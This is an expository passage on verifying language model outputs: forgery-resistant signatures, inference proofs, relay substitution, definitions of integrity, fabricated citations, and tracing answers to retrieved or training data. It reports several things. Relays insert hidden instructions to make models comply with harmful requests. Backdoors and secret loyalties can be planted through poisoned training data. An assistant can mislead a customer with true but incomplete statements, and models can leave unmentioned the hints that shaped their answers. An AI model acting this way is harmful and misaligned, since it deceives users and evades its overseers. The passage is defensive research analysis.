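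A two-dimensional example shows how the check works. Suppose the weights stretch the first direction by 3 and leave the second alone. An output of (1.8, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8) when the checker undoes the stretch, and 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so it lies on the ellipse. An output of (2, 0.8) gives about 1.08, so it came from a different model. APIs that reveal probabilities return their logarithms, which differ from the scores only by a constant that the checker can remove. In tests on four open models, a single generation step was enough to identify the model that produced an output, which was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude.

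To forge an output, an outsider would apparently need to work out the ellipse first. An ellipse in *d* dimensions has *d*(*d* + 3)/2 unknowns, so solving for it takes 8,394,752 sample outputs when *d* = 4,096. An API that shows only a few probabilities at a time needs up to about *d* queries per sample, and the prompts must slowly get longer to stay distinct, so the total query cost is of order *d*³ log *d*. At September 2025 prices, Finlayson and colleagues estimate the cost at over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters.

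The forger must then fit the ellipse by solving about *d*² equations in *d*² unknowns. Standard methods take on the order of (*d*²)³ = *d*⁶ steps. When *d* is 4,096, or 2¹², that is about 2⁷² steps, ignoring constants. This is a much weaker barrier than the 2¹²⁸ attempts it takes to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. A machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 80 minutes, if it could also handle the roughly two petabytes of numbers the method stores. Finlayson and colleagues claim only that forgery is hard, and they cannot rule out a shortcut that avoids the fitting.

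A more immediate limit is that the method needs the probabilities of the possible tokens, and plain text shows only which token the software drew. Many different sets of probabilities could have led to the same word, so the customer can't check the saved reply for an ellipse. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that revealed these probabilities, and it did so for only a few models.

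The checker must also know the secret ellipse, and anyone who knows it can produce outputs that pass. The scheme thus works like a message authentication code, as its inventors note. They suggest that providers could deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party, who would settle disputes. Even then, someone could save genuine sets of probabilities from different replies and combine them into a new reply. Because the ellipse depends only on the last layer's weights, a provider could also retrain every earlier layer without changing the signature.

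### Proving the computation

An auditor with the weights could rerun the request and compare the outputs, but rounding differences between machines make this unreliable, even with the same random seed. These differences also make mathematical proof harder, because a prover has to state exactly which function the server computed.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaces the model with a close copy that uses only whole numbers, so every rounding step has one correct result. A seed that the client helps to set determines the random choice of tokens. The provider publishes a commitment, a short hash that binds it to one set of weights. With each reply, it can then send a proof that those weights, given this prompt and seed, produce exactly this text, including where it stops.

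Sable uses a technique called sumcheck, which lets the checker verify a computation without repeating it. In a simple example, the server claims that a table of 2ⁿ numbers adds up to *S*. The server treats the table as a polynomial *g* in *n* variables, whose values at all combinations of 0s and 1s are the entries. It sends a polynomial *g*₁ in the first variable alone, which should be the sum of *g* over all 0/1 values of the others. The checker confirms that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *S*, picks a random number *r*, and asks the server to justify *g*₁(*r*) in the same way with one variable fewer. After *n* rounds, or about 20 for a table of a million entries, the checker only has to check one value of *g* against the commitment. A server that lied about *S* has to send a wrong polynomial in some round, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a random *r* almost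 certainly exposes the lie. In practice, a hash supplies the random numbers, which lets anyone check the proof later.

Gao and colleagues note that in 2022, proving one prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters took 41 minutes. Sable proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as generating the tokens. The proofs are 106 to 477 MiB, and one processor core checks them in 19 to 56 seconds. The chance of a false proof passing is about 2⁻¹⁰³.

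Exactness reduces quality somewhat, because the proof applies only if the provider serves the whole-number version of the model. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version picks the same most likely token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions. Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models and auditors who can handle large files.

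According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve system hides the weights and produces proofs of about 18.8 MB for a model with 400 billion parameters, but it does not verify random sampling and by default checks only one token per proof. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove replies from closed models on ordinary servers, with normal arithmetic and random sampling. Song's main demonstration took about 450 seconds with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. Part of the argument that the method reveals nothing secret is unfinished.

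Trusted hardware is another way to check the model, and it takes less computation. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. If the program also hashes the weights and signs each reply, a client can check both hashes against published values. This works even if the model is nondeterministic, because the client checks what the machine loaded and doesn't have to reproduce the reply. However, the client has to trust the manufacturer and the seal, and the provider has physical possession of the machine and may try to break the seal.

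Both methods depend on the provider being checked. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) reviewed 120 studies of hosted models and found no cryptographic or hardware protection that customers could adopt on their own against a provider. Someone also has to link the hash of the weights to a named model. Anyone can do this for an open model by computing the hash from the published weights. For a closed model, a proof shows that the provider used the same weights as before, but the customer has to trust the provider or an auditor about which model those weights belong to.

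### What a verified identity is worth

Developers and outside testers check models for dangerous behaviour, but their results apply to a deployed service only if it runs the model they tested. Zhang and colleagues sent disguised harmful requests to official and unofficial endpoints and scored how harmful the answers were. With one disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 at the official endpoint and about 0.67 at the unofficial ones. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 at the official endpoint and 0.04 at one of the resellers. A researcher who used a reseller could have judged a model safer or more dangerous than it was.

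Authentication would prevent that kind of mistake, but it would not show how the service behaves. In the same audit, the fingerprint correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three unofficial services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.82% at the official endpoint. The researchers could not establish the cause.

A hidden system prompt can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. Miao and colleagues point out that a relay can insert instructions that get a model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions or false accounting, and the client cannot tell which. In the first round of tests, four relays also returned calls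 to outside tools even though the requests had switched tools off.

An attacker can compromise the weights themselves. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, from secret loyalties, which lead it to pursue an attacker's interests in many situations without a trigger. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious training documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They judged that models were not yet capable enough for sophisticated secret loyalties but might soon be, and models have improved a great deal since.

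Whether authentication helps depends on when the attacker acted. If someone poisoned the training data before release, the official weights contain the backdoor and will correctly pass every hash, proof and fingerprint check. If a reseller retrained the model afterwards, a commitment to the original weights would reveal the change. Tests on outputs might not, because a backdoored model can behave normally until the trigger appears in its input. These tests can also miss changes that are always active. When Lu and colleagues recalibrated model equality testing for all the honest configurations, it did worse than chance at distinguishing Qwen3.5-27B from a version with its refusals removed.

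The strongest proof available to the customer with the burst pipe would show that the advertised weights produced the reply from a particular input. That input includes the insurer's instructions, which the customer has never seen. If the insurer had instructed the assistant to reassure everyone who asked about a claim, the advertised model would have done so, and the proof would still hold.

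## Does the integrity of an output include its being true?

The reply about the burst pipe could be unaltered, come from the advertised model, and still misstate the policy. It would have integrity in the narrow sense but not in the broad sense, which also requires data to be correct and complete. Security specialists were arguing over these two senses long before companies sold language models.

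### An old disagreement

NIST held a workshop in January 1989 to agree on a definition of integrity, and the participants could not agree. Sandhu (1993), in *On Five Definitions of Data Integrity*, later arranged five definitions from the broadest to the narrowest:

- For Courtney and Ware, data has integrity if its quality meets an expectation that users set beforehand.
- Sandhu and Jajodia count any improper change as a loss of integrity, including well-meant mistakes by staff who had permission to make changes.
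- Several governments' security criteria count only unauthorised changes.
- Biba forbids information to flow from less trusted data into more trusted data.
- Network engineers require that the data has not changed, or at least that any change is detectable.

Courtney and Ware's definition is the only one under which data can lose integrity without changing. The signed file of the older US Code lost integrity in this sense when Congress repealed the section. A model's weights lose integrity in the same way, because they stay fixed while the facts change.

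The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *The Age of Integrity*, defends the broad sense of integrity for AI systems. He argues that a system that fails to guarantee the accuracy of its data has breached integrity even if nobody manipulated the data, just as a website that leaves personal data exposed has breached privacy even if nobody looked at it. Computers already have integrity measures for mistakes, such as the undo button. Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, call for new systems of input, processing and output integrity because AI agents must make decisions from untrusted observations.

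The comparison with privacy is imperfect. Exposed records are dangerous because an intruder might read them, but a wrong figure in a database can do harm without any adversary. In *Artificial Insecurity*, the campaign group Access Now accepts this and goes further than Schneier, treating confident errors, rather than tampering, as the most relevant threat to integrity in language models.

Other researchers classify an error that no adversary caused as a failure of reliability or safety, because engineers can judge ordinary errors by their average rate but have to judge attacks by the worst case. If an assistant misstates coverage for one question in a thousand, an insurer might accept the cost, but an attacker who discovers that question can ask it every time.

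Still, the lack of an attacker does not settle whether an invented fact is an integrity failure, because even integrity in the narrow sense covers accidents. Shirey counts human error, software faults and natural disasters as possible causes of corruption. The better argument for the narrow sense is that when a model invents a fact, there is no original to damage. A disk error replaces a correct value with a wrong one, whereas the invented fact is wrong from the moment the model generates it.

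### Where an invented court case belongs

Several authors have restated the security properties for language models. Under their different definitions, they would classify the same event differently, for example when an assistant gives a lawyer a citation to a court case that does not exist.

In *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models*, Derner, Batistič and colleagues (2024) define integrity as maintaining the "accuracy, validity, and completeness" of the interaction, but they describe a breach as a change to data on its way between sender and recipient. In their example, an attacker intercepts a lawyer's request for relevant precedents and rewrites it to ask for fictional ones, and the lawyer then relies on the false cases. Their description of a breach would not cover a model that invented the same cases in answer to the original request.

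*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) adds Trust and Autonomy to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its "cognitive integrity" means preserving accurate reasoning against adversaries who use legitimate inputs to corrupt it. Aydin puts invented citations under Trust, the justified confidence a person can have in what an AI system asserts. But the definition of Trust also concerns confidence in the face of manipulation, so a model that makes things up without being manipulated fits it awkwardly.

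Aydin's tests do show why a separate category might be useful. In 12,180 trials across seven model architectures, Aydin measured, among other things, how often models supplied invalid DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications). The median rate was 93.1% under prompts designed to provoke the problem, and instructing the models to check themselves brought no improvement at the median. In a related test, Aydin planted errors in the conversation, and such instructions made models adopt the errors about a third more often at the median. These results suggest that telling a model to be careful is a poor substitute for an outside check.

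*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats the invented case as a failure of integrity, which it divides into four kinds. Model integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, for instance by planting a backdoor. Output integrity means that the model has not fabricated what it states. Provenance integrity means that there is an unbroken record from training to output. Semantic integrity means that the model behaves as its developers aligned it to, whatever the language or framing of the request.

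They call fabrication "a normal failure, not an attack", so it needs different controls. To illustrate this, they assume success rates for several layers of defence and calculate what gets through. In their calculation, filters that screen requests for attacks don't reduce fabrication, but checking answers against source documents cuts it from 30% of test questions to 12%. These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements, but the point is sound because an innocent question contains nothing for an attack filter to find.

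In their running example, an insurance officer asks an assistant whether a policy covers damage from a burst geyser (a water heater in Indian usage) and writes "not covered" on the file. The generated text is then a record that someone's claim depends on.

### Turning the properties into a game

Cryptographers define security through games in which an imaginary adversary with certain powers tries to bring about a certain outcome. A system is secure if no efficient adversary succeeds much more often than a baseline. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) build such a game for AI systems in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*.

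They describe a system by two procedures. LEARN turns training data into a model, in one or more rounds. INFER takes a prompt, a context (such as the deployer's instructions and retrieved documents) and the model, and returns a result. A predicate, which is a function that returns true or false, then judges the exchange:

$$\varphi(\text{prompt}, \text{context}, \text{result})$$

The predicate φ returns true if a reply is correct, useful and harmless. Because φ can combine several conditions, it covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. It is false if a reply leaks private data, is wrong or has been tampered with. Availability is a further condition.

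Villa and colleagues then measure two things. The first is completeness, which involves no interference. The system is *p*-complete if φ is true with probability at least *p* for every efficient procedure that picks a prompt and context without access to the model. So *p* describes the hardest questions such a procedure could find, rather than an average over ordinary customers' questions.

In the security game, an adversary picks the prompt and may also have other powers, such as reading the weights, planting training data or inserting text into the context. The adversary wins by making φ false. Trivial wins don't count: someone who trains a model to state that elephants can fly, and then asks it whether they can, has proved nothing. The adversary's advantage is

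$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\text{adversary wins}] - (1-p)$$

As an invented example, suppose that an assistant is 97% complete and that an attacker who can plant text in its context gets an invalid reply 20% of the time. The attacker's advantage is 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17, which leaves out the 3% of replies that would have been invalid anyway.

This neatly avoids the quarrel over the word "integrity". Ordinary errors and successful attacks violate the same predicate but are measured separately. A court case invented without an attack lowers *p*, while one that an attacker induced raises the attacker's advantage. Oddly, an assistant that is wrong 40% of the time whether or not anyone attacks it counts as perfectly secure, because the attacker has no advantage. Readers of this kind of security claim therefore also need to know *p*.

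The game also helps engineers build systems from parts. Suppose φ combines two conditions, φ₁ and φ₂. One model, which Villa and colleagues call the creative one, drafts results that satisfy φ₂. A "boring" one accepts or rejects each draft according to φ₁, and the user sees only accepted drafts. If the two parts have completeness *p*₁ and *p*₂, the whole has

$$p \ge p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

because the whole can fail only when at least one part does. Parts that are 98% and 97% complete give at least 95%. Two parts at 60% guarantee only 20%, so the method needs good components. On the natural reading, the sum also treats an empty reply as a success whenever the checker was right to reject the draft. Otherwise a perfect checker that rejected every draft, correctly, would leave the user with nothing and break the bound.

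### A referee who cannot rule

In the usual game for digital signatures, the adversary wins by producing a valid signature on a message that the key's owner never signed. A computer can check this by running the verification algorithm and consulting a list of signed messages. In Villa and colleagues' game, deciding who won requires evaluating φ, which they describe as "not implementable".

φ has to judge whether an output is correct and useful, but they write that neither property can be defined by an algorithm for a general-purpose system. They imagine a user who asks when the next meeting is and is told that it is the one after the current meeting. The answer is correct but useless. Recognising this requires knowing what the user wanted, and users, developers and regulators may disagree about what a good answer is.

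So the formalism moves the hard part of the problem into φ without solving it. The formalism is still somewhat useful, because proofs such as the one about combining parts hold whatever φ is. But nobody can calculate an assistant's advantage or completeness in general. Researchers can only estimate them for particular tasks, using a test or a human judge in place of φ.

The predicate φ also doesn't have to require truth, because integrity in this sense means conformity to an objective that somebody chose. Villa and colleagues note that without regulation, the developer or provider largely decides what counts as true and ethical. If an institution built a model to assert that elephants can fly, that answer would be what the design intended, and it would satisfy φ.

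### Secrecy against learning

Villa and colleagues put confidentiality and correctness in one framework, which lets them prove that the two can conflict. Their example is a classifier that learns from *n* labelled pictures to tell cats from dogs.

The secrecy requirement is strict. An adversary prepares two training sets that differ in a single item. Someone flips a coin to choose one and trains a model on it, and the adversary has to guess from the model which set was used. Secrecy holds if no adversary guesses correctly with probability above ½ + ε, for some tiny ε.

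Now take the training pictures and swap the labels one at a time, so that a cat becomes "dog" and a dog becomes "cat". Each swap changes one item, so it can change the probability of any particular answer by at most 2ε, or else the adversary could use that answer to guess the training set. After *n* swaps the total change is at most 2*n*ε. But by then every label is reversed, and a classifier that learned well would call cats "dog". If it gives the right answer with probability *p* under either labelling, its chance of answering "cat" to a picture of a cat has fallen from *p* to 1 − *p*. So 2*p* − 1 ≤ 2*n*ε, which gives

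$$p \le \tfrac12 + n\varepsilon$$

In cryptography, ε is normally so small that *n*ε is negligible too. The classifier is then hardly better than a coin flip.

The result is less damaging than it sounds. With 10,000 pictures, the bound permits 95% accuracy even if an adversary guesses right only 50.0045% of the time (ε = 0.000045), which few people would call a leak. The conflict arises when every training item has to be secret to a cryptographic standard, which Villa and colleagues themselves call overkill. A developer could remove the confidential items before training, treat them differently during training, or forbid results that reveal them. Each option requires somebody to decide which items are confidential, and again no fixed rule can reliably replace that judgement about content.

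### Six cases that did not exist

In 2023, lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a suit against an airline in a New York federal court, filed a brief with six citations that ChatGPT had invented. Darapaneni and colleagues say the case made output integrity famous.

The kind of signature Guan proposes would have been valid for those citations, and so would a proof of the model's identity. If an attacker had instead rewritten the lawyers' request, as in Derner and colleagues' example, comparing request hashes would have exposed the attack, although the brief would have been just as worthless to the court.

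Checking the citations was nonetheless easy. Courts publish their decisions and legal databases index them, so there is a reference object. The lawyers who sign a brief answer to the court for its contents. The fault to guard against is invention, and anyone with access to a database can look a case up. "This output has integrity" therefore has an exact broad meaning here, namely that every case it cites exists. (Whether a real case supports the argument is a further question, and somebody has to read the case to answer it.)

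Lawyers have continued to cite invented cases in their filings. Access Now points to a study of two months of American court records that found more than 22 lawsuits in which a judge or an opponent had caught a fake citation.

### Counting invented references

Scientific papers allow measurement on a much larger scale. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. They checked only whether a paper with the cited title exists.

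Software first searched for each title in two large bibliographic databases and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then discarded entries that weren't academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which brought the unmatched share down to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search reduced that share further. Some of the remaining references were real but obscure, so the team used the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT's release as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

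By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% to 0.39% of references in three of the collections and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Extending the trend to the end of the year gives an estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few, scattered among real ones. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Because the method estimates the number of invented references by subtraction, it can't identify which ones they are.

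Most invented references got past moderators and journal editors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers that had unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

A second audit, by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, identified individual fabrications. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the team verified about 97.1 million references that carried a DOI or a PubMed number, and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The total is far below Zhao and colleagues' because the audit covered only biomedicine and skipped references without an identifier,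 but both audits found an increase. An audit of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences, described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), also found that the share of papers with invented references rose, from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

These figures don't measure any model's error rate, because authors delete some bad references before they publish. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) traces direct tests back to Walters and Wilder, who had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Both models are long obsolete, and newer systems can search for sources, which reduces fabrication but doesn't end it. The number of false references in print can keep rising even as models improve, if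 more authors use the models and check references less.

Even a fact that anyone can look up needs an accurate checker. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a citation fabrication rate of 17% in survey papers about language models. The corrected version, based on reference lists taken from the source files of 50 surveys, puts the rate at about 0.14%. Nearly all of the original figure came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the citations. At the corrected rate, a checker that wrongly flags 1% of real references raises about seven false alarms for every fabricated reference.

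### When there is something to compare with

Citations are a favourable case. For other outputs, the four conditions hold less well.

| Output | Reference object | Who answers for it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cited case or paper | Court records or library indexes | The lawyer or author who files it | Look it up |
| Program code | A specification or a set of tests | The company that ships it | Run the tests |
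| "Your policy covers this damage" | The policy wording and the facts of the damage | Probably the insurer | Read the policy, and if necessary ask a court what it means |
| "Claim on the policy instead of paying the plumber yourself" | The customer's priorities and next year's premium | Unclear | None when the customer has to decide |

Code looks like the safest of these, and engineers check huge amounts of it automatically, but tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to include. A mathematical proof can cover every input, and Shirey reserves the plain word "correctness" for what formal verification guarantees. Such a proof shows that a program is consistent with its specification, so a correct program will still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong.

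Advice often has no reference object to check it against. Two sensible people with the same insurance policy might disagree about whether to file a claim, and we can't tell from the outcome who was right, because a good decision can turn out badly. Calling advice "intact" or "integrous" (an obscure adjective Schneier would like to revive) adds nothing to calling it good.

Courtney and Ware's definition partly solves this problem by replacing the perfect answer with an expectation set in advance. An insurer could promise that no more than five replies in a monthly sample of 1,000 will contradict the policy. The insurer would then be accountable for a standard that an auditor could check. But the promise covers the service as a whole, so the customer with the burst pipe still couldn't tell from it whether the reply they received contradicts the policy.

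On balance, the broad sense is legitimate when someone has named the reference object beforehand, and misleading otherwise. Companies have a particular reason to keep the two senses apart when they talk to customers, because a provider that signs its replies can truthfully advertise "output integrity", and many customers will take that to mean the replies are accurate.

### Truth and honesty

Even a perfect check for truth would not test for honesty, which alignment researchers care about more. The truth of a statement depends on the world, whereas a person's honesty depends on whether they say what they believe and refuse to create impressions they know to be false. A person can therefore be honest while saying something false, or dishonest while saying something true.

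Suppose the assistant was trained on last year's policy, which covered burst pipes in empty houses, but this year's policy does not cover them. The assistant tells the customer that the damage is covered. The statement is false, but nothing in the system represented it as false, so it is the closest thing a model has to a sincere mistake.

Now suppose the customer mentions that the house stood empty for six weeks. The assistant's context contains the current policy, which excludes houses left empty for over thirty days, and the insurer has told the assistant to keep customers calm. The assistant replies, "Your policy covers burst pipes. Most customers receive payment within ten days." Both sentences may be true, but the customer will wrongly conclude that the damage is covered, even though the assistant had the information to prevent this mistake.

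Security vocabulary fits the second case poorly. Shirey defines deception as a circumstance that may lead an authorised party to receive false data and believe it. The customer received no false data, so by that definition nobody deceived them. The outdated answer does fit the definition's wording, although no one meant to mislead and the causes Shirey lists, such as masquerade and falsification, are mostly deliberate.

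Villa and colleagues' predicate φ can handle the misleading reply better, because it takes the prompt and context as inputs and could reject an answer that omits a relevant exclusion. But φ depends only on the prompt, the context and the result, so two models that return the same words to the same request get the same verdict, even if one computed that the words were false and the other did not. For honesty, the reference object would have to be whatever functions as belief inside the model. Whether anything in a model counts as belief is disputed, and a customer has no access to it in any case.

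A model can sometimes be honest even when it cannot ensure that its output is true. For example, a model without access to court records cannot verify that the cases it cites exist. It can still be trained to mark them as unverified, and a lawyer who reads that warning knows to look them up before filing.

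## Can an output be traced to the inputs and data that shaped it?

After the insurer rejects the claim, the customer may want to know where the assistant's wrong answer came from. The causes could lie in the model's input or in its training data. Provenance in this sense is a causal history, made up of whatever caused the answer to come out as it did. (Which model wrote the text is a separate matter.)

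### Lineage in a database

Databases set the standard for this kind of tracing. Suppose the insurer asks its database how much it paid for burst pipes in March, and the answer is £1,550. The database can list the three payments that make up that total: £400, £900 and £250. If the £900 payment turns out to be an error, anyone can work out that the correct total is £650. Engineers call this record of where a result came from data lineage.

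Lineage can also record how rows were combined. Suppose a query lists customers with water cover, and a customer qualifies either through a home policy *h* together with a paid premium *p*, or through a landlord policy *l* alone. The database can attach the following expression to the customer's name:

$$h \cdot p + l$$

The dot means the result depended on both rows, and the plus sign means either route was enough. If the premium record is false, the landlord policy still supports the result. Software can build these expressions because every operation in a query follows a known rule and uses identifiable rows.

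A language model offers nothing similar. It scores the next token using every token in its input and billions of weights, which training adjusted in response to an enormous number of documents. A complete list of what entered the calculation would be accurate but useless, because it would name the whole input and the whole training set for every answer.

A better test is whether the answer would have changed without a particular item. Because the model samples its words, the test compares the probability of the answer with and without that item. For example, if the chance of the answer "covered" were 30% with the exclusion clause in the input and 90% without it, the clause would have a large effect. The test can miss a cause when another item would have the same effect. If two documents contain the same clause, removing either one alone may change almost nothing.

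Darapaneni and colleagues propose keeping "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from source data through retrieval and inference to decisions, actions and their effects. An investigator could learn from such a log which documents the assistant retrieved and what it did next, but not which of those documents affected the model's output.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents, add the passages they find to the model's input, and have the model cite them. A reader can check whether the cited passage supports the claim, but the model may have answered from what it learned in training and then attached a passage that agrees, which researchers call post-rationalisation. This matters when what the model learned differs from the documents. After the insurer changes its policy, for example,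 the model may keep describing the old terms while citing the new document.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens in six small open models. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, which no passage now contained, it had used its memory.

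The share of classifiable claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% in the smallest model to 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

The usual automatic check, a program that rates how well a passage supports a sentence, was no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages, even though the passages now contradicted the claims from memory. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained the claimed value, yet the program gave them higher support scores on average than the claims from the passages.

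The exact rates depend on how believable the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share attributed to memory was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures whether a model accepts the supplied text as true. In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model's output included the false value, the true one and an objection that the source looked wrong.

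The best of ten detection methods compared the model's probabilities at the exact disputed token with and without the passages. Given one claim from the model's memory and one from the passages, it correctly identified which was which about 79% of the time. Abbas and colleagues consider this too inaccurate to act on, because the method detects what the model had already learned rather than what it used.

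Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added misleading wording without changing the facts. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article was still in its input.

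Planted words moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These figures measure how easily a few matching words can move a citation, so they don't estimate how often citations are wrong in ordinary use. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct final answers, did no better, though the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points.

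*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests why. The study used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which parts affect the result. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whether the model attached a citation depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in both places.

A value can still be traced to its source when ordinary software copies it and the model only chooses which value to copy. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes ELBA, a system that can restrict what an agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) writes to a file. In 100 tasks, agents compiled bibliographies on computer science topics. ELBA allowed its agent to write only entries from DBLP, an established database of computer science papers. None of its 925 entries had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of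 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. The insurer could have its software copy the relevant clause from the policy and display it beside the assistant's reply. The customer would then know where the clause came from, but not whether it had influenced the reply.

### Tracing an answer to training data

Tracing an output to training data is harder than tracing it to the input because outsiders rarely have access to the training data. For those who do, the simplest method is text matching, which searches the training documents for long runs of words that also appear in the output. A long match is good evidence that the model memorised the passage. But a common phrase may match thousands of documents by coincidence, and text matching misses facts that the model learned from documents that word them differently.

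Influence estimates try to measure cause directly. The ideal experiment would remove one document, train the model again and see whether the answer changed, but that takes a full training run per document. Researchers instead estimate how the answer's probability would respond if one document counted slightly more in training:

$$I(z,a) = \nabla L(a)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here *L*(*z*) is the model's prediction error on training document *z*, and *L*(*a*) is its error on the answer *a*. ∇ gives the direction in which changing the weights increases the error fastest, and *H* describes how the total training error curves around the current weights. Roughly, the score is high if learning the document and learning the answer would change the weights in similar directions. For a model with 8 billion weights, *H* has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

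Even an exact influence score would measure only how the output changes when one page is given slightly more weight. If 10,000 web pages state that home insurance policies usually cover burst pipes, each page's score will be close to zero, although together the pages may have produced the answer.

A third approach certifies a whole dataset in advance. In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) imagine a hospital that wants answers to come from a model trained on its approved records, without revealing them. The hospital signs a description of the dataset that includes a hash of its contents. The provider fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further, and records the change in its weights, Δ*W* = *W* − *W*₀. It then derives a vector *v* of hard-to-predict numbers from secret values tied to the signed description, and computes a fingerprint for each layer:

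$$B = \Delta W \cdot v$$

With each response, the provider sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. The proof shows that the hospital's signature is genuine, that *B* is correct, and that Δ*W* is the difference between the two sets of weights. As in AEX, a hash ties the proof to one prompt and response.

Namazi and colleagues claim that this provides a statistical guarantee that the model was exposed to the dataset. The listed checks don't establish that, because none of them covers training. A provider with the signed dataset could train on something else, record the resulting weights and pass every check. The proof also doesn't show that these weights produced the response, which enters only through the hash. They suggest adding separate proofs of training and inference, which would close both gaps but require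 considerable computation. The paper reports inconsistent timings, with 0.8 to 1.5 seconds per proof in one table and 122 seconds in another.

Even with those additions, a proof would tie the answer only to the dataset as a whole. A doctor could learn that the model had trained on the hospital's cancer records, but not whether a particular survival figure came from those records or from the base model's earlier training.

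### What stated reasoning leaves out

The reasoning a model writes before it answers may be an incomplete record of what caused the answer. The reasoning does affect the answer, because it is part of the input for the answer, but other factors can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

Researchers test whether a model's text reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert prefers option B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and they check whether its text mentions the hint. Early studies found that biased prompts distorted models' explanations, which didn't mention the bias, and later studies found the same omission in reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this history, extends the result to several model families and finds that they vary widely. In every family, models acknowledged hints based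 on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open model's answer, checking the reasoning and the final answer separately.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
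| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

About two-thirds of the final answers therefore did not mention the hint that had changed them. The reasoning did mention it in most of those cases, but commercial services often hide the full reasoning from users. Counting these mentions may also overstate how often the reasoning disclosed the hint's influence, because the classification was based on keywords, and a model can refer to a hint without saying that it relied on it.

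Suppose the customer had written, "My broker says everyone gets paid for this." That sentence might have changed the assistant's answer even if the assistant's explanation cited only the policy. A mention of the broker in the reasoning is useful evidence about what shaped the reply, but the lack of one doesn't show that the broker's opinion had no effect.

### Biba's rule and the claims note

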